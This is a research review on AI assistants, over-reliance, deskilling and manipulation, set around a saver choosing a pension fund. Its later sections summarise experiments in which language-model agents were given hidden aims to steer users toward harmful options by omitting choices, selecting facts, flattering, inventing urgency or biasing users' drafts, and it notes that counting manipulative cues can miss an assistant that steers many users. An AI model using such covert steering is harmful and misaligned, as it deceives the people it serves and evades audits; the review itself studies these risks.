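Skipping a check can be reasonable. If *e* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on it and *c* the cost of a check that would catch the error, checking is worthwhile when *eL* > *c*. If the saver thinks there is a one in ten chance of an error and the wrong fund would cost her £50,000, a check is worth up to £5,000 to her. Checking an answer about a film is worth almost nothing. The saver may wrongly skip a check if she underestimates *e* because the answer is worded confidently, or underestimates *L* because the loss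 is thirty years away. The cost *c* may also be high, since comparing funds takes time and some knowledge, and skill loss would raise it further.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an assistant's explanations rarely make its answers easier to verify, which may be why they so often help less than hoped. Links to sources can make verification easier, and *Is That Clear?* reports that they help people reject wrong answers. But according to *VArify* (2026), citations can also leave the user with a lot of material to review. For example, a saver who is given a link to a 60-page fund prospectus still has a lot to read.

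Shaw and Nave varied the time available and the reward for correct answers. In their second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy, but it did not make people noticeably more likely to follow faulty advice (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). Pooling all three experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people who rejected a wrong answer were more likely to get the puzzle wrong anyway if they were under time pressure. People under the time limit who used the chat at least twice scored 71.3% when the assistant was right, well above the 46.9% that people scored alone with no limit, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

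In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's faulty answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

| Share of puzzles correct | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
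|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, control group | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Yet rewards and feedback don't seem to have reduced the harm from a faulty chatbot. In the third experiment, people in the control group scored about 12 points lower with a faulty chatbot than alone, and people with rewards and feedback scored about 19 points lower. These are rough estimates, because each participant solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. But people with rewards and feedback seem to have done better when the chatbot was faulty mainly because they did better on all the puzzles.

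### What feedback teaches

Shaw and Nave always combined rewards with feedback, so their results can't separate their effects. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money without feedback. The money led people to ask for advice less often and get more answers right, but they still declined to answer far fewer questions than people without AI.

Jones and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback. Their participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, a helpful AI adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. They measured how often people accepted the adviser's position in the fifth conversation.

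When participants learned after each conversation whether they had been right, they followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. So without feedback, four conversations with an adviser that was always wrong did not make them warier of it.

Feedback didn't always protect people either. The first of the four experiments, with 123 students, gave everyone feedback and ended with a question on which the participant had felt unsure. After the unhelpful adviser had given four wrong answers in a row, people still switched to its answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. After the helpful adviser had given four right answers, people gave up a correct answer to follow its wrong advice in 23 of 24 cases, an RSR of about 4%.

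The saver's situation is closer to the experiments without feedback. The harm from fees builds up over decades, and market swings can hide whether she chose well. If her assistant names the wrong fund, she will probably still be using and trusting the assistant years later.

### When deferring is rational

People arguably should defer to a source that is usually right. People don't recheck every road on a map, and a patient who overrules a good doctor on a hunch will usually be worse off. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

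To test this, suppose the saver asks 100 questions, her assistant is right on 90, and she follows it at the rates found in their first experiment. She follows about 83 correct answers (92.7% of 90) and 8 wrong ones (79.8% of 10). She rejects the other 7 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, so about three in four of her rejections are mistakes. She would do better to follow every answer, and at these rates that holds whenever the assistant is right more than about 73% of the time, even if she finds the correct answer every time she rejects a wrong one.

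The rates come from an experiment in which the chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people might behave differently with a better one. The argument is also weaker when the assistant is poor. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people with rewards and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles on their own and could see that many of the chatbot's answers were wrong, yet they still followed over half of the faulty answers they saw. But many assistants are right far more often than that chatbot, at least on ordinary questions, and the 83 right answers may outweigh the eight wrong ones that the saver follows.

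That conclusion depends on where the errors fall. If *eᵢ* is the chance of an error on question *i* and *Lᵢ* is what the error would cost, a person who follows all *n* answers can expect to lose

Σ *eᵢLᵢ* = *n*(*ē* × *L̄* + Cov(*e*, *L*)),

where *ē* and *L̄* are the averages and the covariance measures how far errors gather on the expensive questions. With random errors the covariance is zero, and the assistant's overall accuracy is all that the saver needs to know about it. If someone chooses where the errors fall, the covariance can be large, and the overall accuracy doesn't reveal it.

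Suppose acting on a wrong answer would cost the saver £10 for each of 99 questions and £50,000 for the remaining one, about her pension.

| Assistant | Questions answered correctly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fall at random | 90 | £5,099 |
| Someone places the errors, one of them on the pension | 90 | £50,090 |
| The only error is on the pension, by design | 99 | £50,000 |

If she answered everything herself and was right 60% of the time, she would lose about £20,400 on average. She would do much better by deferring to the assistant with random errors and much worse by deferring to the one that is right 99% of the time, even though the second assistant's record makes it look more trustworthy.

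Someone can choose questions that an assistant will get wrong without controlling the assistant. Marcoccia and colleagues did this with their model, leaving its abilities unchanged. A seller of investment funds could do the same by finding out which kinds of funds are often misjudged by assistants, then inviting savers to ask about one. Mistakes are also unevenly spread when nobody picks the questions, since a model will probably have less information about an obscure fund than a famous one, and a mistake about the obscure fund may well lose the saver more money.

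Deferring to an assistant is therefore reasonable when nobody gains from a wrong answer, but much harder to justify when somebody does. The saver can sensibly let her assistant convert currencies and still check what it tells her about pensions. This requires her to suspect a motive, which people find difficult. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed the unhelpful adviser to mislead participants. The participants noticed that it was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate misdirection as about equally likely explanations.

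She would do better to check the answers that would cost her most if they were wrong than to check a few at random, because a random sample of 10 from the 100 has a 90% chance of missing the pension question. Successfully checking that question cuts the loss from £50,090 to £90, provided she uses a source that the same person hasn't also influenced.

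## What happens to judgement when the assistant is taken away

A saver has to be able to read a fee table herself to check what her assistant tells her about a pension. She needs the same ability when a pension seller comes to her door and she can't consult the assistant. If using the assistant has weakened that ability, she may be worse off in both situations than if she had never had an assistant.

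Researchers have measured how people perform alone after using AI to judge news, look for growths in the bowel, practise mathematics and write code. They often found a drop in performance, but most tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, or during a period when people still used it regularly, so it is less clear that the drop lasts.

### How an assistant could weaken a skill

The most direct way an assistant can weaken judgement is by taking away practice. People get better at solving problems by working through the steps, and an assistant that gives them a finished answer leaves them no steps to work through. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) therefore examines whether using AI preserves or replaces the thinking that builds the skill, as well as whether people rely on it.

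*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) offers some causal evidence for this. In the experiment, 704 people practised fractions with an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers only on request. Some also saw feedback between problems about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds that people asked for a full answer, and it raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about half. But it also prompted people to think about how well they understood the method, which could have helped them even without the extra practice.

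Someone who already has a skill should be slower to lose it. *Brainrot* (2026) gives the example of calculators, which do little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. But even experts forget over many years. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had worked with automated (non-AI) software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

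People may also keep a skill but stop making the effort to use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) mentions an experiment in which viewers' eyes travelled less far across colonoscopy videos when an AI system marked suspected growths. The viewers may have been waiting for the marks instead of searching. A doctor who keeps this habit when working without AI could miss growths she would easily recognize if she looked at them.

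People can also overestimate what they have learned, because following a fluent explanation feels much like understanding the subject. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's logical reasoning scores, but they overestimated how well they had done. This mistake would leave the saver exposed even if her skills were unchanged, because if she believes she understands funds, she has no reason to put the seller off until she can ask somebody.

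The last route is giving up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than it used to. They also suggest that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they could have solved it. The process could reinforce itself, since each use of the assistant makes the next attempt without it less attractive. Liu and colleagues proposed these explanations to fit their results and haven't yet tested them.

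How long a drop in judgement lasts should depend on its cause. A skill that has faded from disuse won't come back after a night's sleep, whereas effort might recover within hours or days. Tiredness after a long session can look like either if researchers test people only straight afterwards. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to test people again after a break and compare them with others who did the same task without AI.

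### Detecting false news over four weeks

The month-long study by Rani and colleagues measured unaided discernment, which is close to what the saver needs at her front door. Of the 105 people they recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed too many attention checks, leaving 67 who completed sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4.

In each session, participants judged two real and two fabricated news items without help, judged them again after up to nine rounds of discussion with the chatbot, and then judged four new items without help. When their first answer was wrong, participants changed it in 81% of conversations, which helps explain the gain of about 21 percentage points while they had the chatbot.

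This design gives two measures of unassisted judgement. The test at the end of a session shows how people do just after using the chatbot, and the test at the start shows how they do about two weeks after last using it. Accuracy on the end-of-session test fell steadily and was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. On the start-of-session test, it was 3.4 points higher in week 2 than in week 0 and 6.8 points lower in week 4, but neither difference was statistically significant.

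However, these scores don't rule out a lasting decline. The 95% confidence interval for the 6.8-point fall runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so the data are just about consistent with a lasting loss as large as the drop after use.

Nearly all the decline in accuracy at the end of sessions was on fabricated items. Accuracy on those fell by about 13 points every two weeks, or 26 points over the month, while accuracy on real news hardly changed. If participants had simply become more trusting, they should have accepted more of the real items too, which would have raised their accuracy on real news. It didn't rise, so they seem to have become worse at telling real items from fabricated ones, unless they were already accepting almost every real item at the start. For someone dealing with a seller who makes things up, believing a false claim is a worse error than doubting a true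 one.

Rani and colleagues think that short-term dependency or mental fatigue explains at least part of the drop, since people had largely recovered by the next session. Fatigue alone doesn't fit very well, because participants had also just finished talking to the chatbot when they took the final test in week 0. If each session was equally tiring, fatigue would have lowered all three scores by about the same amount. Something must have changed over the month. People may have learned to rely on the chatbot, or got bored with a repetitive task and stopped looking closely. A comparison group doing the same task without AI could have separated these explanations, but the study had none, as the researchers acknowledge.

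Despite this, the paper's abstract includes the claim that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities", and its conclusion repeats it without the "may". The start-of-session scores do not establish a lasting decline, so the conclusion should not be cited as a finding of one.

Each test has only four items, so one lucky guess moves a person's score by 25 points, and the result for fabricated news is based on two items per person per test. The paper reports 1,512 ratings for each phase, but 67 people judging four items in each of three sessions would produce only 804.

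The study left out the six of its original 55 items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants could never catch it giving a wrong verdict. This could have made them less watchful than users of an ordinary assistant, or spared them errors that would have misled them further.

The conversations give some evidence that reliance grew. The share of participants' messages containing phrases of agreement, such as "you're right", rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while the share containing phrases suggesting independent thought stayed at around 7%. But matching phrases is a crude way to measure thought. The researchers also saw confidence in the AI grow over the month in 18 of the 67 participants, some of whom said by the end that it had taught them to spot false news. However, the researchers' categories are loose, since they use the same remark by one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism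 and growing dependence.

#### Questions instead of answers

The chatbot's behaviour varied, so Rani and colleagues looked for conversational strategies associated with better judgement of fabricated news. They used a language model to sort the dialogues into 21 strategies and correlated each with accuracy. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

Guiding questions, which lead a person towards working out the answer, correlated with slightly lower accuracy while the chatbot was present (−0.18) and higher accuracy when people later worked alone (0.29). This is what one would expect if questions make people do more of the thinking. But the second correlation was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and when researchers test 21 strategies against several outcomes, a few correlations are likely to pass that threshold by chance.

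Cause and effect could also run the other way, with people who were already good at judging news having conversations in which the chatbot asked more questions. Guiding questions correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy at the start of sessions, and those scores appear to include the first test, which participants took before they had spoken to the chatbot. Asking people how confident they were correlated with worse judgement afterwards (−0.42), although one might expect that question to make people think harder. These results are useful for choosing what to test next, ideally by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives answers.

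### Doctors on days without AI

The study of clinicians that Bengio and colleagues cite covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopies in late 2021. The system marks suspected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors then used it for some examinations but not others.

As Zhou explains, Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so it is unclear how much this harmed patients.

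In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

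The patients differed too, but one of the differences should have raised the detection rate, because a larger share of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas. The decline remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

A Norwegian trial gave a more reassuring result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

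| Share of examinations with a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was taken away than before it was introduced. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 would be outside that range, although the two teams measured different outcomes.

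The trial is weaker evidence against skill loss than these figures suggest. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case they had no reason to get worse when they lost it. The less experienced doctors clearly used its help, but they were still learning, and the experience they gained in the year and a half or so between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

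Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI in the same months that they used it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The drop may therefore be temporary, like the one in the news study, where participants had mostly recovered two weeks later.

Even a temporary drop in judgement could matter a great deal to the saver. If she uses her assistant every day, she is like the Polish doctors, and she never goes without it long enough for her judgement to recover. A seller who catches her without her phone will probably do so only hours after she last used the assistant.

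Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, see the Polish result as "skill reallocation", a sensible change in how doctors spend their attention. A doctor who can count on AI to spot growths may concentrate more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do next. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. In a published reply, Budzyń and colleagues stressed that they had meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

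The evidence in medicine is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Yet Scientific American wrote in June 2026 that this study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", without mentioning the Norwegian trial that appeared two weeks earlier.

### Practising with the answers available

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), first written up as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports a field experiment on people who were still learning a skill. Nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with ordinary access to GPT-4, with a tutor version that gave hints but did not directly reveal answers, or without AI.

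According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with ordinary access to ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17% worse on a test they took alone. Students with a tutor version that gave hints solved 127% more and did about as well on the test as students without AI. The hints prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice produced no measurable gain in learning. Maier and colleagues add that students with ordinary access did not realize they had fallen behind.

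Computer use alone does not seem to explain the harm to learning, because students with the tutor version also had a computer and did no worse than the control group. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* notes that the control group had no computer.

A small trial by the AI company Anthropic produced a similar result with adults. Scientific American reports that 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The engineers without AI scored 67% on average. Those with AI scored 50% and did particularly badly on questions that required finding errors in code.

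In the two experiments, the students and engineers who used AI failed to learn something that others learned by practising without it. This is not skill loss in the strict sense, because they did not forget anything they used to know. The distinction may not matter much for a young saver who has asked an assistant about money since her first job.

### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI also makes people less willing to try. In three experiments with 1,222 people, participants worked through problems with or without an assistant based on GPT-5, which had the correct answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on answering correctly.

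| | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect because it excluded more of the weaker participants from the group without AI. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. As a result, the analysis excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it.

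In the second experiment, the researchers selected people based on a test they took before using AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The reading experiment, which also began with a test without AI, showed clear differences in both solving and skipping, but its final sample had only 168 people.

A session of 10 to 15 minutes is too short for anyone to forget fractions. The people without AI may instead have improved by solving 11 or 12 problems themselves and seeing the right answer after each mistake. Practice seems less likely to explain the gap in reading, because an adult can't learn much about reading from five questions. Reduced effort is a better guess there. Some people may also have been annoyed at losing a tool that had been giving them answers. No money was at stake, so people lost nothing by skipping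 a problem. A saver deciding where to put £50,000 would presumably try harder.

In the second experiment, 61% of participants with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% among people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed differences in ability or motivation. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more determined ones may have preferred hints.

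Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately and say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days. They cite a randomized trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting losses in performance. That result suggests that people who skip practice can still be behind after the initial annoyance or tiredness has gone.

Surveys add little to this. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, people who use AI more tend to report or show weaker critical thinking, but surveys taken at a single moment can't establish that their thinking has declined. People who find reasoning difficult might turn to AI more often. Scientific American reports that 77% of physicians in one US survey worry about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. That figure measures worry rather than lost skill, and the physicians could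 be wrong in either direction, since people can misjudge their own skills, as the students who didn't notice how little they had learned did.

### When assistance improves later performance

People can also do a task better alone after AI has helped them with it. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people working on mathematics problems. Those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those given none. Maier and colleagues cite another experiment in which AI tutors designed around good teaching practice outperformed active learning in a classroom.

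These successes are not typical of people who lose access. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* summarizes a review of AI in education by the OECD, an intergovernmental research body. In several studies, people did better with generative AI but had no advantage once they lost it, and sometimes did worse. Maier and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of coding studies in which AI made people more productive but had no significant effect on what they learned.

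Whether people learn from using AI seems to depend largely on whether they do the thinking themselves. They tend to learn when the AI explains a method and leaves them to apply it, and tend not to when it gives them the result.

### Which skills protect against manipulation

A saver could lose some skills without becoming easier to manipulate. If she can no longer multiply fractions, she can still work out what a fee costs with a calculator, as long as she thinks to ask. Other skills, such as finding adenomas on a screen, do not help in dealing with a salesman.

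Other losses would help the seller a great deal. In the research that Rani and colleagues review, people became better at detecting fake news after being taught about common fallacies, and they believed fewer false headlines when prompted to deliberate. People who were more willing to consider evidence against their views were also less susceptible. Factual knowledge gave limited protection, since even well-informed people find a false statement more believable after hearing it several times. So the saver's willingness to stop and think may matter more than her knowledge of funds.

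The findings on persistence are more worrying than the findings on fractions, because a seller who wants a buyer to sign a contract without reading it benefits if she gives up on page two. He would benefit just as much if she had got used to waiting for an assistant's warning and still waited for one when the assistant was unavailable.

Her judgement could also become biased without becoming weaker. Di Santi and Florida cite experiments in which people kept reproducing an AI's biases when they later made decisions alone. A test of general skill might not detect this. If her assistant has always favored funds from one company, she may still prefer them when someone selling funds comes to her door, which would help a seller from that company and hinder his competitors.

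None of these experiments exposed people to a manipulator after taking their assistant away, so any estimate of the overall effect on the saver is speculative. The news study at least allows a rough calculation. Suppose a share *q* of the false claims she meets reach her when she has no assistant. If she is 21.3 points more accurate with it and 15.3 points less accurate without it than if she had never used one, she judges more claims correctly overall when

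21.3(1 − *q*) > 15.3*q*,

which means when *q* is below about 58%. If the real loss is the 6.8 points found at the start of sessions, the limit rises to about 76%. The calculation assumes an assistant as accurate as the one in the study, and it counts every mistake as equally costly.

Most people have their phones with them far more than half the time, so on these figures the assistant would help with false claims that arrive at random moments. But a seller can choose when to make his claims. If he knows that savers check their emails with an assistant, he will do better to visit them and press them to sign on the spot. They will then have to judge the claims that could cost them most without the assistant.

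## How an assistant with a hidden aim steers its user

In the third pension case, there is no seller. The assistant that the saver would normally use to check a sales pitch is itself steering her towards the expensive fund. It can do this by choosing which funds to show her, selecting which true facts to give her about them, drafting what she writes, or changing its approach as she reacts. Researchers have tested some of these methods far better than others.

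### Leaving out options

Suppose the saver's pension scheme offers forty funds and her assistant lists three, all from a company that pays whoever controls the assistant. She can compare the three carefully, pick the cheapest and still pay too much. She would expect a seller to show her only his own funds, but she may assume that her assistant has looked at all forty.

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, describes a visual version of this. Augmented-reality glasses add computer-generated images to what the wearer sees. In a shop, whoever controls the glasses could make the aisle with the expensive products look brighter, or put virtual blinders in front of things they don't want the wearer to notice. A chatbot can hide options without glasses, because a saver who relies on it for her list of funds never sees the ones it leaves out.

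The main experiments on steering showed participants every option at the start, so the AI could only affect how people weighed them. An assistant that also chooses which options people see might have more influence, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Hidden aims in purchases and personal problems

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI agents built on GPT-4o. About half chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

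Each of these decisions had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, one harmful option resembled an online scam, one exceeded the buyer's budget and had features they didn't need, and one was cheap at first but had recurring fees. The last is much like the saver's expensive fund. Participants rated all four options on a ten-point scale, talked to the agent for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

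The researchers instructed the neutral agent to help the user. They gave the manipulative agent a hidden aim in the form of a score. It would earn 100 points if the user ended up preferring one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same aim and a list of 11 psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Manipulative agent with tactics |
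|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, according to the abstract | 35.8% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| Financial, according to the detailed results | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper gives two sets of figures for financial decisions. The more detailed set is probably right, because its four possible outcomes for each agent add up to 100%. In that set, the gap between the neutral and manipulative agents is 33 percentage points, compared with 26.5 in the other.

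These percentages include people who moved from one harmful option to another, so they overstate how often the agents turned a good decision into a bad one. The ratings are easier to interpret. Before discussing a purchase with the manipulative agent, people rated the good option 6.4 on average and the option the agent was promoting 5.5. Afterwards they rated the good option 5.8 and the promoted one 7.0, so their average preference had switched from the better product to the worse one. The trial had no group without an AI, but the ratings people gave before the conversation are a rough substitute. With the neutral agent, the average rating of the good option rose from 6.2 to 7.2, so a user with a dishonest assistant also misses the help an honest one would have given.

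The list of tactics made no detectable difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people, but their design can't establish this, because even the agent without the list was given the user's personality traits and told to consider the associated weaknesses before each reply. With about 40 people per group, the trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the tactics.

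By the researchers' classification, the agent with the list fabricated information in only 3.9% of its replies about purchases. It more often made the product sound enjoyable (29.8%), drew attention away from a drawback (23.1%) or presented the drawback as an advantage (15.8%), and checking facts would do little against most of these tactics.

Few people seem to have noticed the hidden aim. Of those who discussed purchases with the manipulative agent, 86.8% described it as helpful, and 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. When the agent had the list of tactics, 28.9% mentioned such signs, though the increase could be due to chance. The researchers never asked directly about hidden motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

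The decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers set the buyer's needs and budget. A saver choosing her own pension would know more about what she needs and care more about the result. But she might also be tired or in a hurry, which is less likely in a paid study.

### Choosing which facts to give

Akbulut and colleagues tested a version of the pension case in which the AI was not supposed to deceive anyone. Their nine studies used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covered finance, public policy and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. In the finance studies, people divided a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a stable fund and a risky one, discussed the funds with the AI and then divided the money again.

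Some participants talked to an AI that had a covert goal, such as getting more money into the risky fund, but was told not to invent information or deceive them. Others talked to an AI that had the same kind of goal and was told to use manipulative techniques. A comparison group read cards that also argued for one side. The table shows how many people who started on the opposite side switched.

| Switched to the favored side | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
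|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% (odds ratio 3.05) | 65% (odds ratio 3.44) |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

The odds of switching are the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio of 3.05 means these odds were about three times as high with the AI as with the cards. In finance, the AI also led more people to stake a £1 bonus, or its local equivalent, on the split they had chosen. The share who did so was 52% with the cards, 60% with the AI told not to deceive, and 62% with the AI told to manipulate.

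The finance result is the most worrying for the saver, because an AI told not to deceive her could still get her to move most of her money by arguing for one fund. But neither fund in the studies was a bad choice, so the results measure influence, not harm. The cards were also one-sided, so the odds ratios measure what a conversation adds to biased information. A comparison with balanced information would probably have shown a larger effect.

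The cards may also explain part of the difference between domains. In the health studies, they were reviews from a focus group and changed more minds than the cards in the other domains. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the pooled figures may not describe any one country well.

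#### Manipulative behaviour and success

Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the AI told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the AI told not to deceive. Yet the two AIs changed about the same number of people's minds on policy.

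People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. The AI may have appealed to fear with people who were already resisting. The model that searched for these cues was also right only 57% of the time on difficult cases, judged against human raters.

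Telling the AI to manipulate did sometimes make it more persuasive. In finance, it strengthened the views of more people who already leaned its way, and in health it did better than the other AI on both measures of belief. But how often an AI uses manipulative techniques is a poor guide to how far it moves people, so an inspector who counted guilt trips and false deadlines could pass an assistant that steers many savers.

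The savers themselves might approve of the assistant too. In the finance studies, participants rated how far they agreed that the AI's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average rating was 3.80 out of 5 for the AI told not to deceive and 3.82 for the AI told to manipulate.

#### Whether the truth has an advantage

Costello and colleagues told the same AI models to argue people either out of a conspiracy theory or into one. On average, the models raised belief about as effectively as they lowered it. This result gives only limited support to the hope that an honest assistant might be more persuasive than a dishonest one because the facts are on its side.

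Debunking was still more likely than promotion to produce very large changes of mind. When the models followed instructions, debunking also changed what people were willing to write and post on social media about three times as much as promotion did. The difference in posting rose to 28-fold when conversations in which the models refused to promote a theory were included, so most of that larger gap came from refusals rather than from any advantage of the truth.

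A model is less likely to refuse a request that looks harmless. An instruction to recommend one legal pension fund over another looks like ordinary marketing, whereas an instruction to promote a conspiracy theory is plainly a request to mislead.

### Drafting what the user writes

An assistant can also influence the saver through her own writing. Suppose she asks it to help her write to her sister about which fund she chose and why. If it keeps suggesting arguments for the expensive fund, she may send a letter in favor of that fund and become more convinced of it herself.

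*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether a writing assistant can sway its user, using a language model of the GPT-3 generation. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant's opinion affected both what they wrote, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers in a later survey. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice the assistant's bias, and the team saw the same influence when they repeated the experiment with another topic.

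In a larger follow-up, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 2,582 people in all, and participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*. Its topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift was roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

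Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased AI suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. It says the researchers' explanation is that people who use the suggestions are in effect writing the biased views themselves, which can change what they believe. If, as Particle.news reports, attitudes also shifted among people who did not accept the suggested text, that can't be the whole explanation.

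Drawing on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, Bhat (2026) argues in *Reactive Writers* that people who write with AI spend much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them. This leaves less room for coming up with their own ideas. Even someone who rejects a suggestion has spent time considering what the AI suggested. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

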